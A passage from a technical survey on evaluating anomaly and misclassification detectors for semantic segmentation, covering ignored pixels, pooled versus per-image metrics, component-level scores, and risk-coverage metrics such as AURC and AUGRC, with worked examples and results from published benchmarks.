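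The rule is still in use. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying rare cases, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier to argue that a large improvement on the rare class may barely change AUROC. The arithmetic is correct, as detectors C and D show. Imani, Joudaki and colleagues (2026) go further in *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data*, advising against AUROC as the main metric when fewer than 3% of examples are positive. They compared 20 combinations of classifier and resampling method on each of three datasets, including card fraud with 0.17% positives, and found that even weak models had high AUROCs.

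Imani and colleagues prefer two metrics that require a threshold, the Matthews correlation coefficient and F2, with AUPR as a supplement. The Matthews coefficient is the correlation between predicted and true labels, and F2 combines precision and recall with more weight on recall. Their evidence supports the complaint about AUROC's ceiling, but it doesn't address McDermott and colleagues' main objection. Preferring F2 assumes that misses matter more than false alarms, and prevalence doesn't determine whether they do.

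### Matching the metric to the question

The three metrics measure different properties of the same ranking, and the results for the two STU detectors show how much the choice of metric matters.

| Metric | Question | LIDO | REL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | How many normal points outrank an average anomalous point? | 9.6 million | about 5.6 million |
| AP | If the threshold is the score of a random anomalous point, what share of flagged points is anomalous on average? | 27.5% | 10.7% |
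| FPR95 | How many false alarms come with finding 95% of the anomalous points? | 67.5 million | about 22.5 million |

LIDO is the better choice for a system that acts only on its most suspicious points and can tolerate missing some other anomalous ones. If the system must catch nearly every anomalous point and has a second stage to remove false alarms, REL is better. That second stage would have to reject about 270 normal points for every anomalous one it kept.

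## Which pixels are counted and how they are averaged

A benchmark's rules determine which pixels count toward the ranking metrics and how results from separate images combine into one score. Different rules can give the same detector very different scores.

### Ignored pixels and prevalence

Most benchmarks ignore some pixels, either because their correct label is doubtful or because they lie outside the area of interest. An ignored pixel counts as neither a positive nor a negative, so its score doesn't affect any metric. In *Fishyscapes*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues ignore background pixels with no Cityscapes class, because these may be borderline cases of unfamiliar objects. In the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, Chan and colleagues ignore everything outside the road.

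The table shows how much this matters for six datasets of real road images. The anomalous and non-anomalous shares come from Chan and colleagues and are percentages of all pixels, including ignored ones, so they add up to less than 100%. The prevalence relevant to the metrics is the anomalous share divided by the sum of the two shares.

| Dataset | Anomalous | Non-anomalous | Ignored | Prevalence among counted pixels |
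|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 0.23% | 81.13% | 18.64% | 0.28% |
| CAOS BDD-Anomaly | 0.83% | 81.28% | 17.89% | 1.01% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 13.83% | 82.17% | 4.00% | 14.41% |
| LostAndFound | 0.12% | 15.31% | 84.57% | 0.78% |
| LiDAR-guided Small Obstacle | 0.07% | 36.09% | 63.84% | 0.19% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | 0.12% | 39.08% | 60.80% | 0.31% |

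LostAndFound is a set of German street scenes with small objects on the road. Anomalous pixels make up the same share of all its pixels as in the obstacle track, but its prevalence is two and a half times as high because a much smaller area of road is counted. The chance level of AP rises with prevalence. In *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025) measured an AUPR of 0.73% for random scores on their selection of LostAndFound frames, close to the 0.78% in the table.

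Fishyscapes Lost & Found labels images from the same recordings differently. The original labels cover only the obstacles and a rough outline of the road. Blum and colleagues considered this too easy a test, because an obstacle looks very different from asphalt but is harder to tell apart from parts of buildings. They labelled the rest of the image too, in at least every sixth frame, and dropped scenes in which the obstacles were children or bicycles, which belong to classes that Cityscapes models are trained on. The Fishyscapes images with pasted objects have about 45 million anomalous and 1.8 billion familiar pixels, a prevalence of 2.4%, so prevalence can differ nearly ninefold between two parts of one benchmark.

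### The same detector on the road and on the full frame

PixOOD is a detector that compares small patches of an image with typical patches of each familiar class. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of it, one using the pretrained image network DINOv2 and the other DINOv3, on the 1,203 test frames of LostAndFound. The first test counted only the road region, as the benchmark prescribes, and the second removed all the ignore labels and counted the full frame.

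| Version | AP, road region | FPR95, road region | AP, full frame | FPR95, full frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.46% | 1.81% | 0.20% | 70.49% |
| DINOv3 | 78.86% | 14.61% | 0.31% | 62.11% |

Random guessing would give an AP of about 0.12% on the full frame, so the DINOv2 version drops from an excellent result on the road to one not far above chance. The ranking of the two versions also reverses between the road and the full frame.

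De Martino and colleagues attribute this to the many false alarms that both versions raise off the road. Both tests have the same obstacles with the same scores, and therefore the same threshold for 95% recall, so the off-road FPR can be calculated from the pixel shares in the table above. Road pixels make up about 15% of the negatives on the full frame. The DINOv2 version flags 1.81% of these and 70.49% of all negatives, so it must flag about 83% of the off-road pixels.

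Some of those alarms may be justified. LostAndFound labels only the obstacles and the road, as Blum and colleagues and Chan and colleagues point out, although De Martino and colleagues describe its labels as complete. Removing the ignore labels therefore turns everything else into a negative, including objects that have no Cityscapes class and that an anomaly detector should flag. In the Fishyscapes version of the data, such pixels make up at most about 19% of the image. If the same holds here, the detector still wrongly flags about half of the frame, so De Martino and colleagues' explanation is largely right.

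Their statement that LostAndFound, Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan all count only a road region is true only of LostAndFound and the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan. Fishyscapes Lost & Found counts 81% of all pixels, and the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan counts 96%, with anomalies anywhere in the scene. The warning that standard scores are too optimistic therefore applies only to LostAndFound and the obstacle track. PixOOD's FPR95 is much lower on the obstacle track than on the anomaly track, which fits this pattern, although the road mask is not the only difference between the two.

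Scores do not always fall sharply when the full frame is counted. On OSDaR-AR, a set of 1,800 railway images with virtual obstacles and no ignored pixels, de Martino and colleagues measured APs of 43.62% and 56.75% at the highest resolution for versions of PixOOD trained on railway scenes.

A road mask is reasonable if the deployed system can discard alarms outside the road. But human annotators draw the benchmark's mask, while a car has to estimate where the road is, and a wrong estimate can remove an obstacle along with the background. Some detectors also restrict the search themselves. The detection area column in the results table of *Residual Pattern Learning* (2023) distinguishes methods that search the whole image from one that narrows the area afterwards.

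### Pooling pixels or averaging images

There are two common ways to get one score for a set of images. Pooling puts the pixels of all images into one list and computes the metric once. Per-image averaging computes the metric for each image and takes the mean.

Suppose a test has one day image and one night image, each with one anomalous pixel and three ordinary ones, and two detectors give these scores.

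| Detector | Day, anomalous | Day, ordinary | Night, anomalous | Night, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | .40 | .30, .20, .10 | .90 | .80, .70, .60 |
| F | .80 | .30, .20, .10 | .70 | .75, .25, .15 |

Detector E ranks the pixels perfectly within each image but gives every pixel a higher score in the night image. Detector F makes one mistake in the night image but scores both images on a similar scale.

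| Detector | AUROC, mean | AUROC, pooled | AP, mean | AP, pooled | FPR95, mean | FPR95, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.00 | .75 | 1.00 | .70 | 0% | 50% |
| F | .83 | .92 | .75 | .83 | 17% | 17% |

E is the better detector on all three metrics with averaging, but F is better with pooling. Averaging in effect allows a different threshold for each image, so it hides the shift in E's scores. Pooling is closer to how a car with one fixed threshold would work. Averaging makes more sense for a person who looks at the most suspicious area of every photograph, whatever its score.

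The two methods also weight images differently. Pooling gives each anomalous pixel the same weight, so images with large anomalies have the most influence, whereas averaging gives each image the same weight. This can change the size of a measured improvement even when it doesn't change which detector ranks higher. In *ReinSeg*, adding camera images to a fixed LiDAR network raised the pooled AP on STU by 5.65 percentage points, but the mean gain over the 19 driving sequences was 3.07 points.

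There is no single convention for averaging pixel metrics. Chan and colleagues define those of SegmentMeIfYouCan over the whole dataset, and the STU results in *ReinSeg* also pool all valid points. The metric in TorchUncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.metrics.segmentation.seg_fpr95* and the segmentation mode of pytorch-ood average over images. The TorchUncertainty documentation describes this as "the convention used in the dense OOD-detection literature".

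The code in TorchUncertainty also differs from its documentation. It computes one FPR95 for each batch of images and weights the result by the batch size, so it gives a per-image average only if each batch holds a single image. For detector E, FPR95 would be 0% with the two images in separate batches and 50% with both in the same batch. Changing the batch size, which normally affects only speed and memory, can therefore change the score.

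### Images without anomalies

TPR divides by the number of positives, so AUROC, AP and FPR95 have no meaningful value for an image without anomalies. A per-image average has to leave such images out or assign them an arbitrary value. TorchUncertainty's segmentation metric has no rule for skipping them, so it includes whatever value its FPR95 function returns in the average. Pooling avoids the problem by adding the pixels of anomaly-free images to the negatives, so false alarms in those images still count.

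In many benchmarks, every image contains an anomaly. Blum and colleagues removed frames without anomalous objects from Fishyscapes Lost & Found, and every image in the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan has at least one anomaly. Neither benchmark directly measures how many false alarms a detector raises during an ordinary drive.

A dataset that includes images with and without anomalies also allows a separate test of whether a detector can tell which images contain one. Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026), in *AD4AD*, ran this test on AnoVox, a set of simulated driving scenes in which about 14.8% of frames contain anomalies. One version of the detector PatchCore could tell which frames had an anomaly (image-level AUROC of .99) but was very poor at locating it (pixel-level AP of .02).

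### Why neighbouring pixels are not independent samples

The 200 million pixels in a hundred street images provide far less evidence than 200 million independent examples would. Pixels on one object share its colour, texture and lighting, so a detector that misses one of them will probably miss its neighbours. The way detectors compute scores adds to this dependence. For example, the DINOv2 version of PixOOD computes one set of features per 14-by-14-pixel patch, so about 10,700 patches determine all two million scores in a LostAndFound frame.

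A standard formula from survey statistics shows how large the effect can be. If n pixels come in groups of m, and the correlation between the results for two pixels in the same group is ρ, then for estimating a rate such as recall at a fixed threshold they are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent pixels. With a correlation of .5, an object of 2,500 pixels is worth about two. A confidence interval that treated the pixels as independent would be about 35 times too narrow.

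Bootstrapping, the resampling of whole images described for FPR95, avoids this mistake. Each draw takes as many images as the test set contains and gives one value of the metric, pooled or averaged as in the original result. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the values form an approximate 95% confidence interval. Two detectors can be compared by evaluating both on the same draws and recording the difference each time, since an image that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Storing a histogram of positive and negative scores for each image makes this fast, because each draw then only requires adding histograms.

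Images can depend on one another too, as video frames do. Rai and colleagues base their work on the strong correlation between obstacle maps in consecutive frames. The 1,203 test frames of LostAndFound come from only 13 scenes, and Chan and colleagues found nearly identical frames among them. Resampling individual frames would still give too narrow an interval for such data, so the bootstrap should draw whole sequences or locations, although even that interval is rough with only 13 of them.

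*ReinSeg* bootstraps over sequences to get a 95% interval of 1.81 to 4.48 points for its mean gain in AP per sequence. The gain was positive in 16 of the 19 sequences. The pooled gain of 5.65 points can lie outside this interval because the interval is for the mean gain per sequence. An interval for the pooled gain would require pooling the data points from the sequences drawn in each bootstrap sample and recomputing AP.

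### Counting objects instead of pixels

Large objects can dominate pixel metrics, as in the example of the overturned lorry. Objects in the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan range from 122 to 883,319 pixels, so the largest counts as much as about 7,200 of the smallest. Chan and colleagues grouped objects by size and found that detectors covered small ones less well and more often missed them completely.

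Component-level metrics give each object the same weight. A component is a connected region of pixels with the same label, where diagonal neighbours count as connected. Computing these metrics requires a threshold to turn the anomaly scores into predicted regions.

The usual measure of how well two regions match is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels they share divided by the number that belong to either. Chan and colleagues use an adjusted version, sIoU. For a true component k, let K̂(k) be all the predicted components that touch it and A(k) the pixels of all other true components. Then

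$$\text{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap \hat{K}(k)|}{|(k \cup \hat{K}(k)) \setminus A(k)|}$$

The adjustment matters when one prediction covers several objects. If a single predicted region covers two 100-pixel objects and the 10 pixels between them, the ordinary IoU of each object is 100/210, or .48. The adjusted version removes the other object's 100 pixels from the denominator, which gives 100/110, or .91. Chan and colleagues argue that, for a car, identifying which areas are anomalous matters more than counting the objects in them.

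False alarms require a measure for each predicted component k̂. Component precision is the share of its pixels that lie on true components K:

$$\text{PPV}(\hat{k}) = \frac{|\hat{k} \cap K|}{|\hat{k}|}$$

In the example, it is 200/210, or .95. A true component counts as found (TP) if its sIoU exceeds a limit τ, and as missed (FN) otherwise. A predicted component counts as a false positive (FP) if its precision is τ or less. The component F1 score combines the counts:

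$$F_1(\tau) = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FN + FP}$$

With τ = .5, the example has two detected objects, no missed objects and no false positives, so F1 is 1. One false region elsewhere would reduce F1 to .80. SegmentMeIfYouCan averages F1 over values of τ from .25 to .75 in steps of .05.

This result depends on how the scores are converted into regions, a step that the ranking metrics don't require. By default, SegmentMeIfYouCan uses the threshold with the best pixel-level F1 on the test set, which requires the test labels. Participants may submit their own regions instead. For the six methods that Chan and colleagues examined, a different threshold would have improved the average component F1 by up to 4.1 percentage points.

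The default procedure also deletes predicted regions smaller than 500 pixels on the anomaly track and 50 on the obstacle track. Without this step, maximized entropy, the best detector on the obstacle track in the original comparison, had 758 false regions instead of 158 at τ = .5, and its average F1 fell from 54.2% to 30.3%. On the anomaly track, the number of false regions from an ensemble of networks rose from 1,511 to more than 1.5 million, most of which must have been tiny. But the filter would also delete a perfect outline of the smallest obstacle, which has only 18 pixels.

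Per-region overlap (PRO), the quantity behind the AUPRO metric used in industrial inspection, is simpler. It is the share of each true component that the detector flags, averaged over components:

$$\text{PRO} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\frac{|k \cap \hat{P}|}{|k|}$$

Here |K| is the number of true components and P̂ is the set of all flagged pixels. PRO is recall with equal weight for each object. It doesn't include false alarms, so a detector that flags the entire image gets a PRO of 1.

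Another option is to label every object separately and require the detector to separate them too. *OoDIS* (2024) does this for existing road-anomaly datasets and reports average precision over object instances, which is not comparable with average precision over pixels.

### When pixel and object metrics disagree

The table shows three pairs of detectors that compare differently on pixel metrics than on component metrics. The F1 scores are comparable only within a pair, because the evaluations differ between pairs.

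| Test set | Detector | AP | FPR95 | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | Road inpainting | 52.6% | 47.1% | 40.2% |
| | SynBoost | 70.3% | 3.1% | 40.4% |
| SOS road videos | RbA | 86.2% | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| | Maximum logit | 74.4% | 21.0% | 31.4% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | RbA | 90.9% | 11.6% | 46.8% |
| | RbA with OoDDINO | 85.6% | 7.7% | 54.9% |

In Chan and colleagues' results, SynBoost scores far better than road inpainting on both pixel metrics, but the two tie on component F1. Road inpainting finds 257 of the 388 obstacles at τ = .5, against SynBoost's 203, but also produces more false regions, 586 against 363. F1 weights a missed obstacle and a false region equally, so a metric that penalised misses more heavily would favour road inpainting.

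The largest reversal is in Rai and colleagues' tests on SOS, a set of German road videos. RbA has better pixel scores than the maximum logit but less than a quarter of the component F1. RbA may find the large obstacles, which contain most of the anomalous pixels, and miss many small ones. A badly placed threshold could also explain the low F1, which is plausible because RbA reaches a component F1 of 60.9% on the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

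The last pair shows the effect of working with objects directly. *OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) adds an object detector to RbA and uses different thresholds inside and outside the boxes the detector proposes. This lowered AP by 5.3 points but improved FPR95 and component F1. The average sIoU fell from 55.7% to 46.2%, so the improved F1 doesn't mean the method outlines objects more completely. Component precision rose from 52.1% to 55.2%, which suggests cleaner predicted regions account for at least part of the F1 gain.

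PRO and pixel AP can rank detectors differently because PRO leaves out false alarms. In the AnoVox tests by Genilotti and colleagues, one version of the detector RD4AD has a PRO of .91 and an AP of .16, while Tiny-Dinomaly has a PRO of .90 and an AP of .66. Their similar PRO scores mean that they cover the anomalous objects about equally well, but RD4AD also flags far more ordinary road.

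## Misclassification detection: when the model decides what counts as an error

In misclassification detection, the positives are the model's own mistakes, so AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 can favour the model that makes more of them.

### Two models, two sets of errors

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argue that AUROC and AUPR for misclassification cannot be compared directly between models. Each model gets different examples wrong, so the metrics are computed on a different binary classification problem for each model. OOD results are usually comparable because the examples and their labels stay fixed. Two scores from one fixed model, such as its entropy and one minus its confidence, are also comparable because both are evaluated on the same errors.

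Extra errors that are easy to detect can raise AUROC. Suppose a model makes 20 subtle errors in 1,000 pixels and has an AUROC of .80. A worse model makes the same 20 errors plus 180 obvious ones, which all get higher anomaly scores than any correct pixel. If the subtle errors still outrank 80% of the correct pixels on average, AUROC rises to (180 × 1 + 20 × .80)/200 = .98.

Another problem with AUPR-Error is that its chance level is the error rate. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) notes that differences in AUPR between models on one dataset were typically similar to the differences in their classification performance. *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (2020) considers AUPR comparable only between models of similar accuracy.

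Segmentation models tend to fail in the same places. *Trusting Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Some and Namboodiri, 2024) examined the errors of three models on Cityscapes, with mean IoUs of .55, .67 and .69. All three failed in similar regions, often along the edges of objects. This overlap makes comparisons between models less arbitrary, but a weaker model still has more errors to detect.

The results for FSNet, the failure detector by Rahman and colleagues, show why such a comparison is hard to interpret. FSNet trains its segmentation model together with the detector, so the detector is tested on that model's own set of errors. With one network design on Cityscapes, FSNet's AUPR-Error was 67.8%, against 55.5% for SynthCP, an earlier detector with a separately trained segmentation model. Rahman and colleagues checked that the two segmentation models were similar. The models had mean IoUs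 of 29.9% and 29.8%, but FSNet's mean class accuracy was four points higher.

Neither figure gives the share of wrong pixels, so a higher error rate could explain part of the gain. AUPR-Success did fall slightly, from 99.2% to 99.0%. But AUROC rose from 92.9% to 94.4%, so at least some of the gain probably comes from better detection.

Comparing the errors that remain after each model discards its least confident pixels avoids this difficulty. Suppose model A makes 200 errors in 1,000 pixels and gives them all lower confidence than any correct pixel, while model B makes 20 errors and gives them all higher confidence than any correct pixel.

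| Model | Errors | AUROC | AP | FPR95 | Errors left after discarding 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, perfect ranking | 200 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 100 of 900 (11.1%) |
| B, worst ranking | 20 | 0 | .01 | 100% | 20 of 900 (2.2%) |

A has the best possible score on all three ranking metrics and B has the worst, yet A is left with five times as many errors. A would have fewer errors left than B only if each model discarded more than 180 pixels.

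### Risk, coverage and AURC

Letting a model decline to answer when its confidence is low is called selective classification. Coverage is the share of pixels that the model keeps, and selective risk is the share of kept pixels that are wrong. If pixel i has confidence gᵢ, and eᵢ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, then at a threshold τ

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[g_i \ge \tau], \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbf{1}[g_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[g_i \ge \tau]}$$

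After discarding 100 pixels, model A has a coverage of 90% and a risk of 11.1%. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage, and the risk at full coverage is the model's error rate. The area under the curve, AURC, is the average risk over all coverages from 0 to 1, so a lower AURC is better.

Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above 0 if the model makes errors, because the model must keep some of them at high coverage. For an error rate ε, the lowest possible value is

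$$\text{AURC}^* = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon)$$

Excess AURC is AURC minus this minimum. Its purpose is to remove the effect of accuracy and leave only the quality of the ranking.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, recommend plain AURC. They argue that the goal is to prevent silent failures, or errors that nobody notices, either by making fewer errors or by flagging them. Many confidence methods change how the classifier trains or predicts, so a metric that tests only the confidence ranking can reward a method that causes additional, easily detected errors.

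Their experiments on image classifiers compare ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the true class, with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier many times with randomly disabled units and averages the results. Averaging also tends to improve the predictions. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet ranks its own errors better, but Monte Carlo dropout makes fewer errors and has the lower AURC.

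| Method | Accuracy | AUROC for errors | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfidNet | 73.3% | 88.9% | .073 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 75.5% | 87.5% | .067 |

Jaeger and colleagues compared twelve scores on convolutional networks and nine on vision transformers across six datasets. They also tested corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and new classes. No published method beat the maximum softmax probability across all these settings.

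Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can lower an accurate model's AUROC. Their transformer for CIFAR-10 was right on 98.8% of images and so confident that 32-bit softmax rounding affected 82% of its outputs. Its AUROC for detecting errors was 85.9% with 32-bit numbers and 94.9% with 64-bit numbers. The extra precision did not change the AUROC of the less accurate convolutional network. They recommend converting the logits to 64 bits before the softmax.

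### AUGRC and the weight of confident errors

AURC has a flaw of its own, which Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, set out to correct. Their team includes three of the four people who had recommended AURC. Selective risk divides by the number of kept pixels, so a few confident errors make it very high when coverage is low. Traub and colleagues divide by the number of all pixels instead:

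$$\text{generalised risk}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i\,\mathbf{1}[g_i \ge \tau]$$

AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage. Lower values are again better. The next table gives all the metrics for models A and B, with random rankings for comparison.

| Model | AUROC | Errors kept at 90% coverage | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, perfect ranking | 1 | 100 | .021 | 0 | .020 |
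| A, random ranking | .5 | 180 | .200 | .179 | .100 |
| B, random ranking | .5 | 18 | .020 | .020 | .010 |
| B, worst ranking | 0 | 20 | .098 | .098 | .020 |

Excess AURC still depends on accuracy. The two random rankings are equally uninformative, but A's excess AURC is nine times B's. Jaeger and colleagues described excess AURC as a pure ranking metric, but Traub and colleagues reject that description.

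AURC also puts B's worst ranking far behind A's perfect one, despite B's advantage at 90% coverage. B's 20 most trusted pixels are all wrong, so its risk is 100% up to a coverage of 2% and still 20% at a coverage of 10%. In general, an error that is the r-th most trusted of n pixels adds

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=r}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\ \text{ to AURC, and about }\ \frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{r}{n}\right)\ \text{ to AUGRC}$$

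With 1,000 pixels ranked by confidence, an error on the top pixel raises AURC nearly eleven times as much as an error on the 500th, but raises AUGRC only twice as much. AP and AUROC differ in a similar way.

Because of this weighting, AURC can rank a model higher even when it has both lower accuracy and a worse AUROC. Suppose two models each label 1,000 pixels. Model X is wrong on its 100 most trusted and 100 least trusted pixels, and model Y is wrong on the 300 pixels ranked 301st to 600th from the most trusted. Y has a worse AUROC than X (.43 against .50) but a better AURC (.25 against .34). X has the better AUGRC (.100 against .165). Ranking Y higher makes sense for someone who keeps only the most trusted 30% of pixels, where Y has no errors. At 90% coverage, however, 33% of Y's kept pixels are wrong, compared with 11% of X's.

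Traub and colleagues found the same kind of reversal on CIFAR-10. A score from Deep Gamblers, which trains the classifier with an option to abstain, had higher accuracy and a better ranking than the entropy from Monte Carlo dropout, but a worse AURC. Four very confident errors out of 446 caused much of the difference, and the images with such errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Label noise could be an even greater problem in segmentation, where annotators' outlines are imprecise.

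In a comparison of 13 scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the datasets. The rankings under each metric were stable across resampled test images, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance.

For right-or-wrong labels, AUGRC depends only on the accuracy a and on AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

AUGRC is half the probability that two randomly drawn pixels are both misclassified, or that only one is and it gets a higher confidence score than the correct one. Higher accuracy and a higher AUROC always improve it. The formula also lets us calculate AUGRC from published results. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet gets .057 and Monte Carlo dropout gets .053, and AURC ranks them in the same order.

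It can also separate the causes of an improvement. With the maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-100, switching from the convolutional network to the transformer raised accuracy from 75.1% to 91.6% and AUROC from 87.4% to 90.3%. AUGRC therefore fell from .055 to .011. The rise in accuracy alone would have lowered it to .013, so better ranking accounts for very little of the gain.

Researchers who want to measure only the ranking have a reason to keep AUROC. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) argues that AUROC can "normalize" differences in accuracy between networks, and warns that risk-coverage curves that cross are not necessarily comparable. AUROC's chance level and maximum are the same at any error rate. But AUROC cannot adjust for how easy each model's errors are to spot, as the 180 blatant errors showed, and a higher AUROC does not mean that a model leaves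 fewer errors undetected.

AUGRC doesn't settle that question for every use either, because it averages over all coverages, including those where a model discards most of the image. As a result, its scores for A's perfect ranking and B's worst ranking are almost equal. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for uses where some coverages are irrelevant. Between 80% and 100% coverage, the average generalised risk is 10% for A and 2% for B, which matches B's advantage at the realistic settings.

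Counting every wrong pixel equally is another limitation, because a model that mislabels all pedestrians can still be right on nearly all pixels. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes that accuracy often fails for pixel-level tasks and recommends metrics that accept other measures of loss. AURC and AUGRC accept them, but AUROC needs each prediction to be labelled right or wrong.

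### When flagging an error counts as a false alarm

An OOD benchmark treats every familiar pixel as a negative, even if the model mislabels it. If a detector flags a pedestrian mislabelled as road, the warning is useful, but the benchmark counts it as a false alarm. Jaeger and colleagues object that most work on OOD detection for classifiers is meant to catch wrong predictions but tests something else.

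The size of the conflict depends on which pixels count as positive. Suppose an image has 900 familiar pixels that the model labels correctly, 60 familiar pixels that it labels wrongly and 40 pixels of an unknown object. Detector G ranks all the mislabelled and unknown pixels first, in random order. Detector H ranks the unknown pixels first and all the familiar pixels after them, in random order.

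| Positives | AUROC, G | AP, G | AUROC, H | AP, H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar errors only, unknown pixels ignored | 1.00 | 1.00 | .50 | .07 |
| Unknown pixels only | .97 | .43 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | .70 | .51 |

G ranks every wrong pixel above every correct one, but its AP on the OOD labels is only .43. If an alarm means "do not trust this label", the combined labels are the right ones to score against, and G is perfect. If it means "there is an unknown object here", for example when selecting images for a new training set, G's extra alarms are false.

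Combined labels also depend on the model, so their results are no easier to compare between models. They can hide poor OOD detection too. If 5% of pixels are errors on familiar classes and 0.3% belong to an unknown object, 94% of the positives are familiar errors, so a detector can score well while missing the unknown object. Work that targets both tasks, such as *Concurrent Misclassification and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Semantic Segmentation via Energy-Based Normalizing Flow* (2023), therefore needs separate results for each task as well.

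As a compromise for tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues propose leaving misclassified familiar examples out of the evaluation. G and H would then both be perfect at finding the unknown pixels. The exclusion prevents useful warnings from counting as false alarms, but it gives each model a slightly different test set. They therefore still report AURC, which gets worse when a less accurate model leaves fewer correct examples in the test.

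Removing the misclassified familiar images changed the rankings considerably. On wildlife camera photographs, with some classes held out of training, Deep Gamblers had the best AUROC of twelve scores under the usual OOD labels but fell to eighth after the removal. It had been second worst at finding errors on the ordinary test, so leaving errors unflagged probably raised its AUROC under the usual labels. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, the maximum softmax probability rose from seventh to second.

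The two tasks can favour different scores even without this conflict. For transformers with 91.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100, the maximum softmax probability found errors better than the maximum logit, with an AUROC of 90.3% against 84.5%. The maximum logit was better at finding images from each of three unfamiliar datasets, by 1.5 to 2.4 points. The comparisons on unfamiliar datasets leave out misclassified familiar images, and accuracy is the same for both scores, so neither factor explains the reversal.

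### Do the rankings carry over in segmentation?

At the pixel level, an OOD score can help find errors. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2023) tested this on three segmentation models trained on Cityscapes. The score was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a pixel's output lies from the typical outputs for its predicted class, allowing for how those outputs vary. Rejecting pixels with large distances greatly reduced risk but also reduced coverage, including on driving datasets the models were not trained on.

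Henriksson and colleagues define risk as one minus IoU, so their risk values are not the share of misclassified pixels. Their example safety requirements are a risk of at most 15% and a coverage of at least 50%. Before any rejection, the models' mean IoUs on Cityscapes give risks of 17.5% to 19.9%, so the models would have to reject some pixels even on familiar streets. A dataset counts as in-distribution if some threshold meets both requirements, so the label depends on how well the model performs on that dataset. The study uses only one score, so it cannot show whether the best score for OOD detection is also the best for detecting errors.

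*VALUES* (Kahl, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on both tasks, but for whole images. Failure detection meant finding poorly segmented images and was measured by AURC, with a risk based on the Dice score. Dice is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined size. OOD detection meant finding images from a different source and was measured by AUROC. In the lung scan dataset, the unfamiliar cases were nodules of a different texture or malignancy. In the other dataset, the models trained on images from the video game GTA5, and the unfamiliar cases were real images from Cityscapes.

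The study distinguishes uncertainty due to ambiguous data from uncertainty due to the model's lack of knowledge. A common way to estimate the second kind is to measure how much several versions of a model disagree.

| Task | Best type of uncertainty, lung scans | Best type of uncertainty, street scenes |
|---|---|---|
| OOD detection | mostly model-related | model-related |
| Failure detection | model-related | data-related |

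The same type of uncertainty therefore worked best for both tasks on the lung scans but not on the street scenes. This difference may come from the design of the street data, in which Kahl and colleagues randomly swapped the labels of some classes, such as road and car, with a probability of one third. The swaps created large ambiguous areas where a model would fail even on familiar images, and they suggest that these areas made data-related uncertainty more useful for finding failures.

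Ensembles of five networks did well at both OOD detection and failure detection. Stochastic segmentation networks, which learn to produce several plausible segmentations of one image, were best at OOD detection on the street scenes but fell short in failure detection. A good OOD result is therefore weak evidence that a method will detect failures, although ensembles seem a fairly safe choice for both tasks.

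These image-level rankings also depend on how a method turns its uncertainty map into one number, so a score that ranks pixels well can still rank images poorly. Kahl and colleagues tried summing the uncertainty over all pixels, taking the most uncertain patch, and averaging only the pixels above a threshold. On lung scans, the sum mostly reflected the size of the nodule. The best choice varied between datasets, and the choice mattered a great deal in OOD detection for malignant nodules.

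Kahl and colleagues question whether pixel-level failure detection has a plausible use, since a person would review a whole scan and not individual pixels. That objection is convincing for medical images, but in a car nobody can review each frame in time. The planning system could instead treat distrusted pixels as possible obstacles, and the number of wrong pixels that remain trusted would then matter directly.

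## Adaptive calibration error: equal-count bins and their effects

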